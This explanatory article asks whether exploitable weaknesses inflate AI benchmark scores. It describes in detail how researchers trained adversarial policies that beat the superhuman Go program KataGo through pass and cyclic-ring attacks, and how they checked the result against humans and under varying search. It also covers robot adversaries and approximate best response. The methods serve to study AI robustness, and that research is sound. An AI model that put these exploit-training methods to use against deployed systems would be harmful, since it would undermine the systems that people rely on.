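# Does exploitable brittleness inflate AI benchmark scores?

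## What a test score measures and what a hidden weakness does to it

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or games with a scoring rule. People commonly call a system superhuman when it scores above human experts or wins a run of matches against them. The best-known case comes from the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Go programs have become much stronger since. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced one of them, KataGo. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

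Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had nonetheless beaten an earlier version of the same program, KataGo, in 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He used a cyclic attack, which leads the program to form a ring of stones, misjudge the ring's safety and lose it. He had learned the strategy by studying the games of a computer opponent that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained solely to beat KataGo. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about the level of an international master in chess, which is very good but still well below the professionals whom KataGo beats.

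A long run of wins or a high test score can be accurate even when the system has a weakness that rarely shows. The difficulty is in what people conclude from these results. How much the weakness matters depends on what the score was meant to establish.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

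A group is alive if the opponent can never fill its last liberty. Players usually make a group safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The attacker would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye stays open. A surrounded group without two eyes is normally dead. Its owner can still save it by capturing one of the surrounding groups first, and the side with more liberties usually wins such a race. Telling living groups from dead ones is one of the first things a Go player learns, and misjudging a large group often decides the game.

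A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points that it occupies or surrounds. White receives extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second, and the half point prevents a draw. Human players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer play that scores the final board mechanically. A program that passes too early under such rules can lose a game that two humans would agree it had won.

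When the players differ in strength, the weaker one may start with several black stones already on the board. Shin took two of these handicap stones against KataGo, an advantage worth about 18.5 points, and won the series 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Afterwards he said he still wasn't confident he could beat the program consistently with that handicap. Pelrine, by contrast, gave a KataGo bot nine handicap stones and won, though Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

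### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu, who described it in 2019. Its central neural network takes in a board position and gives two main outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from that position.

The network learns by self-play, in which the program plays against itself and trains on the resulting games. It starts from random play and uses no human games (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Before each move the program searches ahead, and the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search picked and the value towards the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced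 4.2 million games. Wang and colleagues attacked a later network, trained on about 57 million games.

The search method is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step of the building, a playout, starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every point taking the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

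Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P(c) is the probability that the policy gives it, n(c) is the number of playouts through it, N is the total number through all the alternatives, and k is a constant (1.1 in Wu's program). The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which have had few playouts, and it shrinks as playouts accumulate. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, evaluates it with the network and averages the result into every position above it. After a set number of playouts, it plays one of the moves it explored most, usually the top one.

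Visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move, measure how much it searches. Search improves on the network's evaluations and partly corrects their errors, but still relies on them. If the network rates a doomed position as safe, the average evaluation stays wrong until some playouts go far enough to reach the capture.

Wang and colleagues used Elo ratings to estimate how KataGo's strength grows with search. A gap of d points between two players gives the stronger one an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Without search, the KataGo network was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts per move it reached about 3,063, within the world's top 500, and with more than 128 it was superhuman. At 512 playouts its estimated rating was 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. That gap implies that KataGo would win about 98%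 of games against him.

Nobody played those games. The estimate chains together results between programs, anchored by a few matches against humans. It assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by roughly the margin the ratings predict. Shin's series tested the gap directly, though with only three games. Some analysts had suggested beforehand that a top human might need a six-stone handicap. After months of studying the program, Shin won two of the three games with a two-stone handicap.

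### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Take any test made up of cases, where a case may be a question or an opponent's way of playing. Let s(x) be the system's chance of success on case x, and D(x) the probability that the test draws that case. Average-case performance is the expected success over the test distribution:

A = Σ D(x) · s(x)

A benchmark score is an estimate of A from a finite sample: count the successes and divide by the number of cases. Worst-case performance ignores how likely each case is:

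W = min s(x), over every case x that an opponent can bring about

If the test draws its cases from that same range, W can never be higher than A, because a minimum cannot exceed an average. That is the only constraint between the two numbers, so a system can have an A of 0.999 and a W of zero.

The second definition depends heavily on what "can bring about" means. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would win trivially and reveal nothing about the program. Wang and colleagues therefore let their attacker only place stones or pass at the board, as any player may. It can also run a copy of KataGo's network on positions of its choosing, as anyone can with an open-source program.

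Worst-case performance has no natural yardstick in a game, since even a perfect player may lose if the rules favour the other side. Exploitability supplies one. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write v(π, σ) for the expected result of a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ. The most that any strategy can guarantee is the value of the game:

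v* = max over π of [ min over σ of v(π, σ) ]

The exploitability of a particular strategy π is the amount by which its guaranteed result falls short of that:

E(π) = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

The strategy σ that does the most damage to π is the best response to π. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as what the best response earns minus what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. The two definitions agree in a zero-sum game.

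Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap colours between games. If both play perfectly, each averages ½. A program that some opponent can beat every time, with either colour, can guarantee itself only 0. Its exploitability is the gap between those two scores, ½, which is the maximum. This makes exploitability a crude measure of skill. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program with one clever losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. For a game like Go, the second measure is the informative one, because everyone already knows that no program plays perfectly.

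Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. That is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers can instead train an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. Its results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well. Such a player need not be good at Go. On FAR AI's *Human games*, a page of game records, a novice beats the adversary behind the cyclic attack by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, even though that adversary beats its victim, so the ratings' assumption of transitivity fails here.

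Ordinary matches can fail to reveal how exploitable an agent is, even when the opponent is excellent. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation. The agent lost 0.72 units a game against a near-perfect player, which looks like moderate weakness. The best response to it would have won about 2.4 units a game, averaged over the two seats, as much as a best response wins against someone who plays at random. The near-perfect player played soundly but had no way to find this agent's particular mistakes and steer towards them.

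### A weakness that arises in one game in 1,000

Suppose a Go program wins 99% of its games against strong opponents but always misplays a certain kind of position, which arises in one ordinary game in 1,000. This weakness lowers its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 games, chance alone typically shifts the win rate by about 0.3 points (one standard error), so nobody could detect the weakness from the score.

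Nor is the test certain to contain a single instance. If the games are independent, the chance that none of n games shows the weakness is (1 − p)^n, where p is its frequency. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of at least one instance the tester needs (1 − p)^n to fall to 0.05, so that

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or roughly 3,000 games. Even then the tester holds one odd loss among thousands of results, with nothing to mark it as a sample of something systematic.

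Now suppose the opponent knows about the weakness and can steer 80% of games into the bad kind of position, where the program loses 95% of the time. The opponent then wins at least 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of games. The program has not changed, and it still wins 99% of games against everyone else. The bad kind of position now comes up in 80% of games instead of 0.1% because the opponent deliberately steers toward it.

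The figure of one in 1,000 is probably too high. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings of the dangerous sort probably arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games, and that a notable one turns up in top professional play only every few years. If the rate were one game in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 games for the same 95% chance of seeing one. Match records against humans are far shorter. Wang and colleagues anchored their ratings to ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They note that a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. A 20-game record is also very unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears in one game in 1,000.

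Heavy use did not reveal the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it before them.

### Two kinds of inflation

Inflation is the amount by which a score overstates the ability readers take it to show. It can arise in two ways, which have different remedies.

In one case, the score accurately reflects performance on the test, but the reader infers too much from it. As far as anyone can tell, KataGo's rating predicts how often it beats opponents who play Go in the ordinary way. Someone who concludes from the rating that no human can beat KataGo is making a claim about its worst-case performance, and the rating gives no information about that. Playing more ordinary games would not correct this mistake.

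In the other case, the score is too high even for the ability the test was designed to measure. Suppose a mathematics test is meant to show how well a language model solves a certain type of problem, but the questions and answers were in the model's training data, a fault known as contamination. The model may then score well by recall, so that its score overstates its average-case performance on new problems of the same type.

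The two can add up. Let S be the reported score, T the system's true success rate on the kind of case that the test should represent, and R its success rate over the range of cases that readers have in mind. Then

S − R = (S − T) + (T − R)

where the first bracket is the error in the measurement and the second is the excess in the inference. To take invented numbers, a model might score 90% on a published test, 82% on fresh questions of the same type, and 70% when the questions come in any phrasing a user might choose. A reader who expected 90% from it in use was wrong by 20 points, of which 8 came from the test and 12 from the reader's own assumption. If the reader has a hostile opponent in mind, R becomes the worst-case figure W, and the second bracket can swallow nearly the whole score.

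Retesting on fresh cases drawn in the same way as the old ones will reveal a faulty measurement, because the score will drop even without an opponent. It won't reveal that people inferred too much from a correct score, because that score will stay the same. Detecting that problem requires testing a different range of cases or searching for ones the system fails.

Go is a fairly pure example of excessive inference from an accurate score, because every game is new, the rules settle who won, and a program cannot beat a professional by having seen the answers. Language-model benchmarks are open to both inflated scores and excessive inference, and the two are harder to tell apart. Suppose researchers reword a question without changing its answer, and a model that was right becomes wrong. If the test is meant to measure problem-solving however a problem is phrased, the lost points show that the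 original score was inflated. If it is meant only to measure success on questions written in its own style, the original score was accurate, and the mistake is to infer a broader ability from it. Many benchmarks don't specify which they are meant to measure, so the size of each problem is open to argument.

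## How an opponent is trained to beat a superhuman Go program

The method that exposed KataGo's weakness was first used on simulated robots. Earlier attacks on game-playing agents mostly altered what the agent observes, for instance by adding faint noise to an image. Few real attackers can do that. A pedestrian, for example, can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving about in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent's behavior in a shared environment could be enough to make an agent fail.

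The researchers took agents that another group had trained by self-play, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, in two-player physical games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner, so that it no longer learned, and trained a new blocker against it. Freezing makes the problem much easier because the runner's reactions become part of the environment, like friction, and any standard method of learning from reward will work. The new blocker received a reward only at the end of each game and had no access to the runner's network. Its training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

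The original blocker won 47% of games against this runner, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a constant. The blinded runner lost 78% of games against the original blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. The runner had therefore been losing to the adversary because it could see the adversary's body. Unusual behavior alone did not have this effect, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games.

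The attack worked less well in a sumo game, where a player loses as soon as it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary beat two others only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

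These results left open whether the victims lost only because they were weak. They were the best agents of their kind but well below human ability, and a slight change in a few joint movements can topple a legged robot. Better training might remove such faults, since in theory idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as a hard test of this idea because it played far above human level, in a game where every opponent is already trying to make it lose.

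### Access to the victim

The attack on KataGo also uses a frozen victim, but the attacker has slightly more access than in the robot experiments because it can run the victim's network on any position. It still cannot inspect or copy the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Someone could beat KataGo by training the same program for longer or letting it search more deeply, but that would not be an attack in the intended sense because it would not reveal a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much compute the adversary used as well as its win rate. They also looked for a failure of transitivity, in which the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats easily.

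The adversary's training adapts KataGo's self-play, in which one network plays both sides and learns from both sides' moves. The adversary instead plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, and trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn. Learning from the victim's moves as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The adversary's network is also much smaller than the victim's. It has 6 blocks of layers, while KataGo's strongest network at the time had 40. The adversary's network needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

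### Searching with the victim's replies

KataGo's ordinary search uses one network to judge both players' moves. On its own turns it favours the moves that look best for itself, and on the opponent's turns the moves that look worst for itself. It therefore assumes that the opponent judges positions as it does. This assumption would undermine an adversary, because once the adversary had learned that a position was a trap, its search would predict that the victim would avoid it and so would give little weight to moves that set the trap.

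Wang and colleagues changed the search so that, when a walk down the tree reaches the victim's turn, the program runs the victim's own network on the position and samples a move from the probabilities in its policy output. The program still chooses the adversary's moves with the usual formula. If the victim's policy gives 90% probability to a blunder, about 90% of the walks through that position continue with the blunder, which raises the average value of the moves leading there. The averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move, which suits a network trained only on the adversary's turns.

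This sampling variant needs little compute because it runs the victim's network only once to predict a reply. It's close to exact when the victim plays straight from its policy, without search. KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but the sampling variant skips this step because it could take up to eight times as much compute. When the victim does search, it will sometimes find a defence that its raw policy misses, so the sampling variant underestimates the victim.

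The recursive variant removes that error by running the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so an adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need around 2.5 million network evaluations to choose a single move. Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly for comparison.

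A shallower simulation of the victim can provide some of the benefit. Pelrine examined five positions in which the sampling adversary had thrown away a certain win against a victim using a million visits. In two of them, the adversary found the winning move by simulating just 10 of the victim's visits. The hardest position needed 100,000. Five positions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that some of the adversary's losses came from predicting the victim poorly rather than from a sound defence.

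### From random play to the strongest network

The adversary's network starts with random weights. The attacker has no access to KataGo's weights, but Wang and colleagues also saw an advantage in starting from scratch. A network with random weights explores odd ways of playing, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better Go player.

A random player loses every game against a strong one, and when every result is a loss, the results give it almost nothing to learn from. KataGo's training code already partly addresses this by having the network predict other facts about each game, such as which player ends up owning each point of the board. The network can learn from these even when it always loses.

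The rest of the remedy is a curriculum, in which the adversary trains against victims of increasing strength. KataGo's developers had published networks from every stage of its training, and the earlier ones could serve as weaker victims. For their first adversary, Wang and colleagues used six of these checkpoints, starting about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and ending with the strongest network. None of the victims used search. The adversary moved on to the next victim whenever it won more than half its games.

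Their second adversary trained on a curriculum of 28 stages. It began against a tiny early network and worked through eleven checkpoints that played without search. After that, the victim's network stayed the same while its search grew from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of games before the next increase.

### The pass-adversary

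The first attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the attack took an estimated 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The pass-adversary takes a small territory in one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. The victim surrounds these stones, and a human would regard them as dead. The victim then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The version in use removes such stones only from areas that are provably safe, and the victim has passed before making its areas safe. The adversary scores its corner, while the victim scores almost nothing for the much larger region it seemed to control.

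In a sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost in 247, and in the other three it did not pass and won. After its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time and forecast a win by 134.5 points on average, although passing next would lose the game by about 86 points. The board contained the information needed for a correct forecast, since the adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly.

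KataGo did lose the game it was set to play, even though two humans would have removed the dead stones and given it the win. As Wang and colleagues point out, KataGo receives the rules as part of its input, had trained under variants of these rules, and was running with its options for human-style play switched off. But the result is little evidence about superhuman Go, because without search the network plays at the level of a weak professional, and with 32 visits it was already immune to this adversary.

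### The patch and the second attack

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its sole remaining legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory, which is territory enclosed by groups that the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed every turn. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither searched. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version, which confirms that KataGo had lost because it passed early.

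The patch also had a flaw. In a Go standoff called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both sides should leave it alone. A player with no other useful move should pass, but the patch forbids that. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights found this flaw and repeatedly set up such standoffs. It lost to the unpatched program, so it had exploited the patch rather than KataGo itself.

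Restarting the main attack from random weights against patched victims produced a different adversary, called the cyclic adversary. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network without search, and all 1,000 against the unpatched one. It also won the large majority of games against KataGo at superhuman settings with search on.

| Player | Training games | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's computing |
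|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 92,000 | 20.4 | 0.13% |
| Cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 14% |
| KataGo's strongest network | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | 100% |

Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. The difference comes from the end of the curriculum, where the victim searched thousands of positions before each move, and that search counted toward the adversary's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, was already nearly as effective. Both computing percentages are, if anything, too high, because the figure for KataGo is a low-end estimate. Even so, the adversary's training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is more than six years on one GPU and well beyond what a curious player could do at home.

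The adversary's strategy changed during training. An expert on the team (the paper names Pelrine) sampled games at intervals to follow the changes. At first the adversary won through a variety of small captures with no pattern a human could describe. About 40% of the way through, it was luring the victim into building large groups with few liberties, then surrounding them with stones that the victim could capture at any moment but often didn't. By about the halfway point, it was usually targeting ring-shaped groups. These early ring attacks still failed against victims that used search, apparently because the capture came so soon after the decisive mistake that a short search could find it. Towards the end, the adversary began setting traps that delayed the capture by several more moves.

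### The course of a cyclic game

In one game that Wang and colleagues annotate, the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. The adversary plays White.

White's opening is poor. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning as Black is above 90%, and a strong human in the same position would also expect to win. At move 20 White starts a small, square formation of stones in the top left of the board. By normal standards these stones are soon dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. The annotator suspects that this helps White later, because a program that is already strong in an area tends not to answer moves there.

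At move 74 White begins to use its dead stones. Black has been building around them, and over the next hundred or so moves Black's stones join into a ring with White's stones inside. White meanwhile surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring is now cut off from the rest of Black's position and doesn't have two eyes. It is in danger, but Black still has several ways to save it.

KataGo, playing Black, has dozens of turns in which one defensive move would save its ring of stones. A person who has played Go for a few months might find that move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. At move 189 White closes the last escape, and Black can no longer save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has lost too many stones to recover.

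In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. By then the position may have been lost for many moves. In some games the estimate swings back and forth before settling on defeat. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change more gradually.

The adversary gives up most of the board to build the ring, so if the capture fails, it has almost nothing left and loses by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's page of game records, lists adversary wins by 106.5 to 137.5 points against the patched network without search. In the games it lists against the same network with 4,096 visits, the adversary lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

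The team analysed ten games that the adversary lost, and all contained a ring or a near-complete one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. This was partly because its sampling search predicted that the victim would not defend, so it did not prioritise the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but its moves were also consistent with tidying up a game that it expected to win.

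### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar attack. They call the trained opponent an approximate best response because it approximates the opponent that would score highest against the victim. Their method can also handle games with hidden information, such as poker, where it uses the victim's known strategy to work out how likely each hidden hand is. Go has no hidden information, so there the method becomes a tree search that takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy, much like the sampling variant used against KataGo.

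They tested their adversary on Go against replicas of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, that searched 800 positions per move. When trained directly against these replicas, the adversary won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against another. They report that its win rate reached around 90% when training instead raised the replica's search in steps from 1 position per move to 800. Wang and colleagues estimated from the published curves that the adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions per move.

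Neither figure can be compared directly with the results against KataGo. The replica is private and has never played a human, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from about the top 300 players in the world to slightly superhuman. The AlphaZero work makes it less likely that the weakness is specific to one program's code, but it leaves more doubt than the KataGo attack about whether the victim was superhuman when it lost.

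### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and training finds only some opponent. In the notation used earlier, if σ′ is the adversary that training produced, then

E(π) ≥ v* − v(π, σ′)

A win still scores 1 and a loss 0, so v* is ½. An adversary that wins 65% of games leaves its victim with an average score of 0.35, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. An adversary that wins 40% gives a lower bound of −0.1, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot be negative.

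In the first AlphaZero results, the version that lost 40% of games to its adversary was stronger in direct play, winning about 77% of games against the version that lost only 20%. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker version was less exploitable, and warned that choosing by head-to-head results could mean choosing the more vulnerable program. The warning is sound, but loss rates of 20% and 40% are both too low to establish which program was more exploitable. They measure how hard each program was to attack with this method in a fixed amount of training, and the curriculum later showed that this training had fallen far short.

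In simple card and pursuit games, where a computer can work out the exact best response, the method achieved between 95% and 99.9% of that response's value against near-optimal opponents. In larger games the exact value can't be computed, and the bound can be far too low. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, the trained adversary won 1.26 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. An older method that uses poker-specific rules had won 4.02 per hand against the original Slumbot, after the method's designers restricted how it could bet in the early rounds.

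Although a successful attack proves that a program has a weakness, a failed one is very little evidence that it has none. The pass-adversary lost 1,000 straight games to the patched KataGo, which gave no sign that the program was still exploitable, but the cyclic adversary later won every game against it.

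## How researchers check that the wins expose a real weakness

Wang and colleagues wrote several simple attacks by hand to compare with their trained adversaries. One of them, which plays random legal moves, won every game against a strong Go network that played without search. The network was a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training. When the team stopped the network from passing early, the random player won no games.

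A high win rate alone is weak evidence for any one explanation. The winner may simply be the stronger player, or the result may depend on a quirk of the rules. The victim may be searching too little to play at its usual strength, or the flaw may be limited to one program. Researchers can test each explanation separately.

### A circle of wins

If the cyclic adversary beat KataGo by being better at Go, it would also beat the people whom KataGo beats. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 620 points. KataGo's estimated rating was already 4,500 at 512 playouts, so the adversary would need a rating above 5,100 to win that often through skill, more than 1,200 points ahead of the best human.

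The adversary plays like a beginner. The team put it on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. The novice on the team who beat it with both colours also beat the pass-adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points, according to FAR AI.

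The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No rating scale can represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next. When the paper came out, the claim that KataGo beats professionals rested on estimated ratings, but Shin's 2026 match, which he won with two handicap stones, supports it.

The games against humans put the adversary at an unfair disadvantage, because it chose its moves by simulating KataGo's replies rather than a person's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better simulation would have changed much, since the attack doesn't even work well on every version of KataGo. The tiny early network that the adversary first trained against is far weaker than the final one but resists the finished attack much better. Pelrine suspected that this isn't because the early network is better at detecting the danger. It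 makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group under attack.

A circle of wins does not by itself establish an interesting weakness. With unlimited computing power, a player could in principle work out and memorise a winning line against any imperfect program, learn nothing else, and still complete the circle.

Limiting the adversary's training compute is not enough either, because a more efficient training method might produce a better Go player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute. Wang and colleagues say this might be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack. They therefore look for an adversary that takes much less compute to train than its victim but loses to players the victim beats. Such an adversary has probably found a specific weakness that others could feasibly find as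 well.

The paper does not define "much less". Training the final cyclic adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but a version trained with 4.7% as much already won 64.6% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final adversary also did not win by looking further ahead. It did best when it examined between 128 and 600 positions per move, and examining more did not help and may have hurt. A player that won through general skill would normally benefit from more search.

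### The objection about the rules

When the team published the pass-adversary, some Go players thought it had not really won. One wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on a Go server's forum, that the adversary looked as if it had "lost really badly to katago". A commenter in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo deserved credit because it had played as its human users would want and had lost only under rules designed to make scoring easy for computers.

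One of the paper's authors replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and would have lost the sample games under every form of area scoring it had ever supported. Area scoring counts a player's stones and the points they surround.

Another commenter accepted most of this but thought it mattered little, because such positions may have been too rare in training for the network to learn about them, and a small amount of search is enough to avoid the trap. The commenter compared KataGo without search to a tired driver on a road strewn with realistic dummies of children. The driver would eventually hit a real child among the dummies, but that would not mean driving lessons should prepare people for such roads.

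That argument doesn't affect the cyclic adversary's wins, which come from capturing a large group. Captured stones leave the board during play under any rules, so the result doesn't depend on which stones the players agree are dead at the end. One commenter in the same discussion looked at the new games and wrote that KataGo's blunder was very serious and that this answered the complaint about technicalities.

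Wang and colleagues also checked that passing played no part. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the patched program, which cannot pass early, so the attack doesn't need an early pass. The patch had introduced a fault of its own, but the adversary also won 973 of 1,000 games (97.3%) against the original program, so the attack doesn't need the patch either.

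Games against the patched program usually continue until neither side can change who owns any point, according to *Cyclic attack*, a page of the team's game records. The eight wins it lists at 4,096 visits had margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points, far more than the 6.5 points White receives for moving second.

Strange play alone does not account for the cyclic adversary's wins. One handwritten attack, which plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can, did win 45% of the games in which KataGo's strongest network played Black without search. But none of the handwritten attacks worked well once KataGo had 4 visits per move, and none worked well against the patched version even without search.

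### Win rates as the victim searches more

Unlike the pass-adversary, the cyclic adversary also beats KataGo when the program searches enough to be superhuman. Its win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but it stays well above half. These are its results against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 99.6–100% |
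| 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1 million | 50 | 41 (82%) | 68.6–91.4% |
| 10 million | 50 | 36 (72%) | 57.5–83.8% |

Fifty games is a small sample, so the intervals matter. They are Clopper-Pearson intervals, the kind that Wang and colleagues use in their graphs, and they come directly from the binomial distribution. For w wins in n games, the lower end is the true win rate p₁ at which w or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate p₂ at which w or fewer wins would occur only 2.5% of the time:

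Σ (i = w to n) C(n, i) · p₁^i · (1 − p₁)^(n − i) = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to w) C(n, i) · p₂^i · (1 − p₂)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n games are wins. With w = 36 and n = 50, the solutions are p₁ ≈ 0.575 and p₂ ≈ 0.838. The true win rate at ten million visits could therefore be much lower than 72%, but it is very unlikely to be below half. If two players were evenly matched, a given player would win 36 or more of 50 games in only about one in 770 such matches.

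The intervals for 4,096 and one million visits do not overlap, so the extra search clearly helped KataGo. The further drop from 82% to 72% is five games, which could easily be chance.

Ten million visits per move is far more than anyone uses in practice. A search that size takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo's developers used about a hundredth as many visits in matches against professionals. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, less than one for every 16,000 of KataGo's. However, to finish the games in a reasonable time, the team split KataGo's search into 1,024 parallel threads, which favoured the adversary because it tends to weaken KataGo's play for a given number of visits.

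When KataGo searches more, the adversary's win rate could fall because KataGo forms fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at recognising it. The adversary also predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more, which could also lower its win rate.

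To separate these effects, the team tested KataGo on fixed positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo then searched those positions again with more visits. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. So more search does improve its judgement of rings.

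The finished adversary partly compensates with the longer traps it learned late in training. Pelrine compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the older version's wins at lower search. In each game he counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the earliest possible capture. The average was 8.4 moves at ten million visits and 6.4 at the lower setting.

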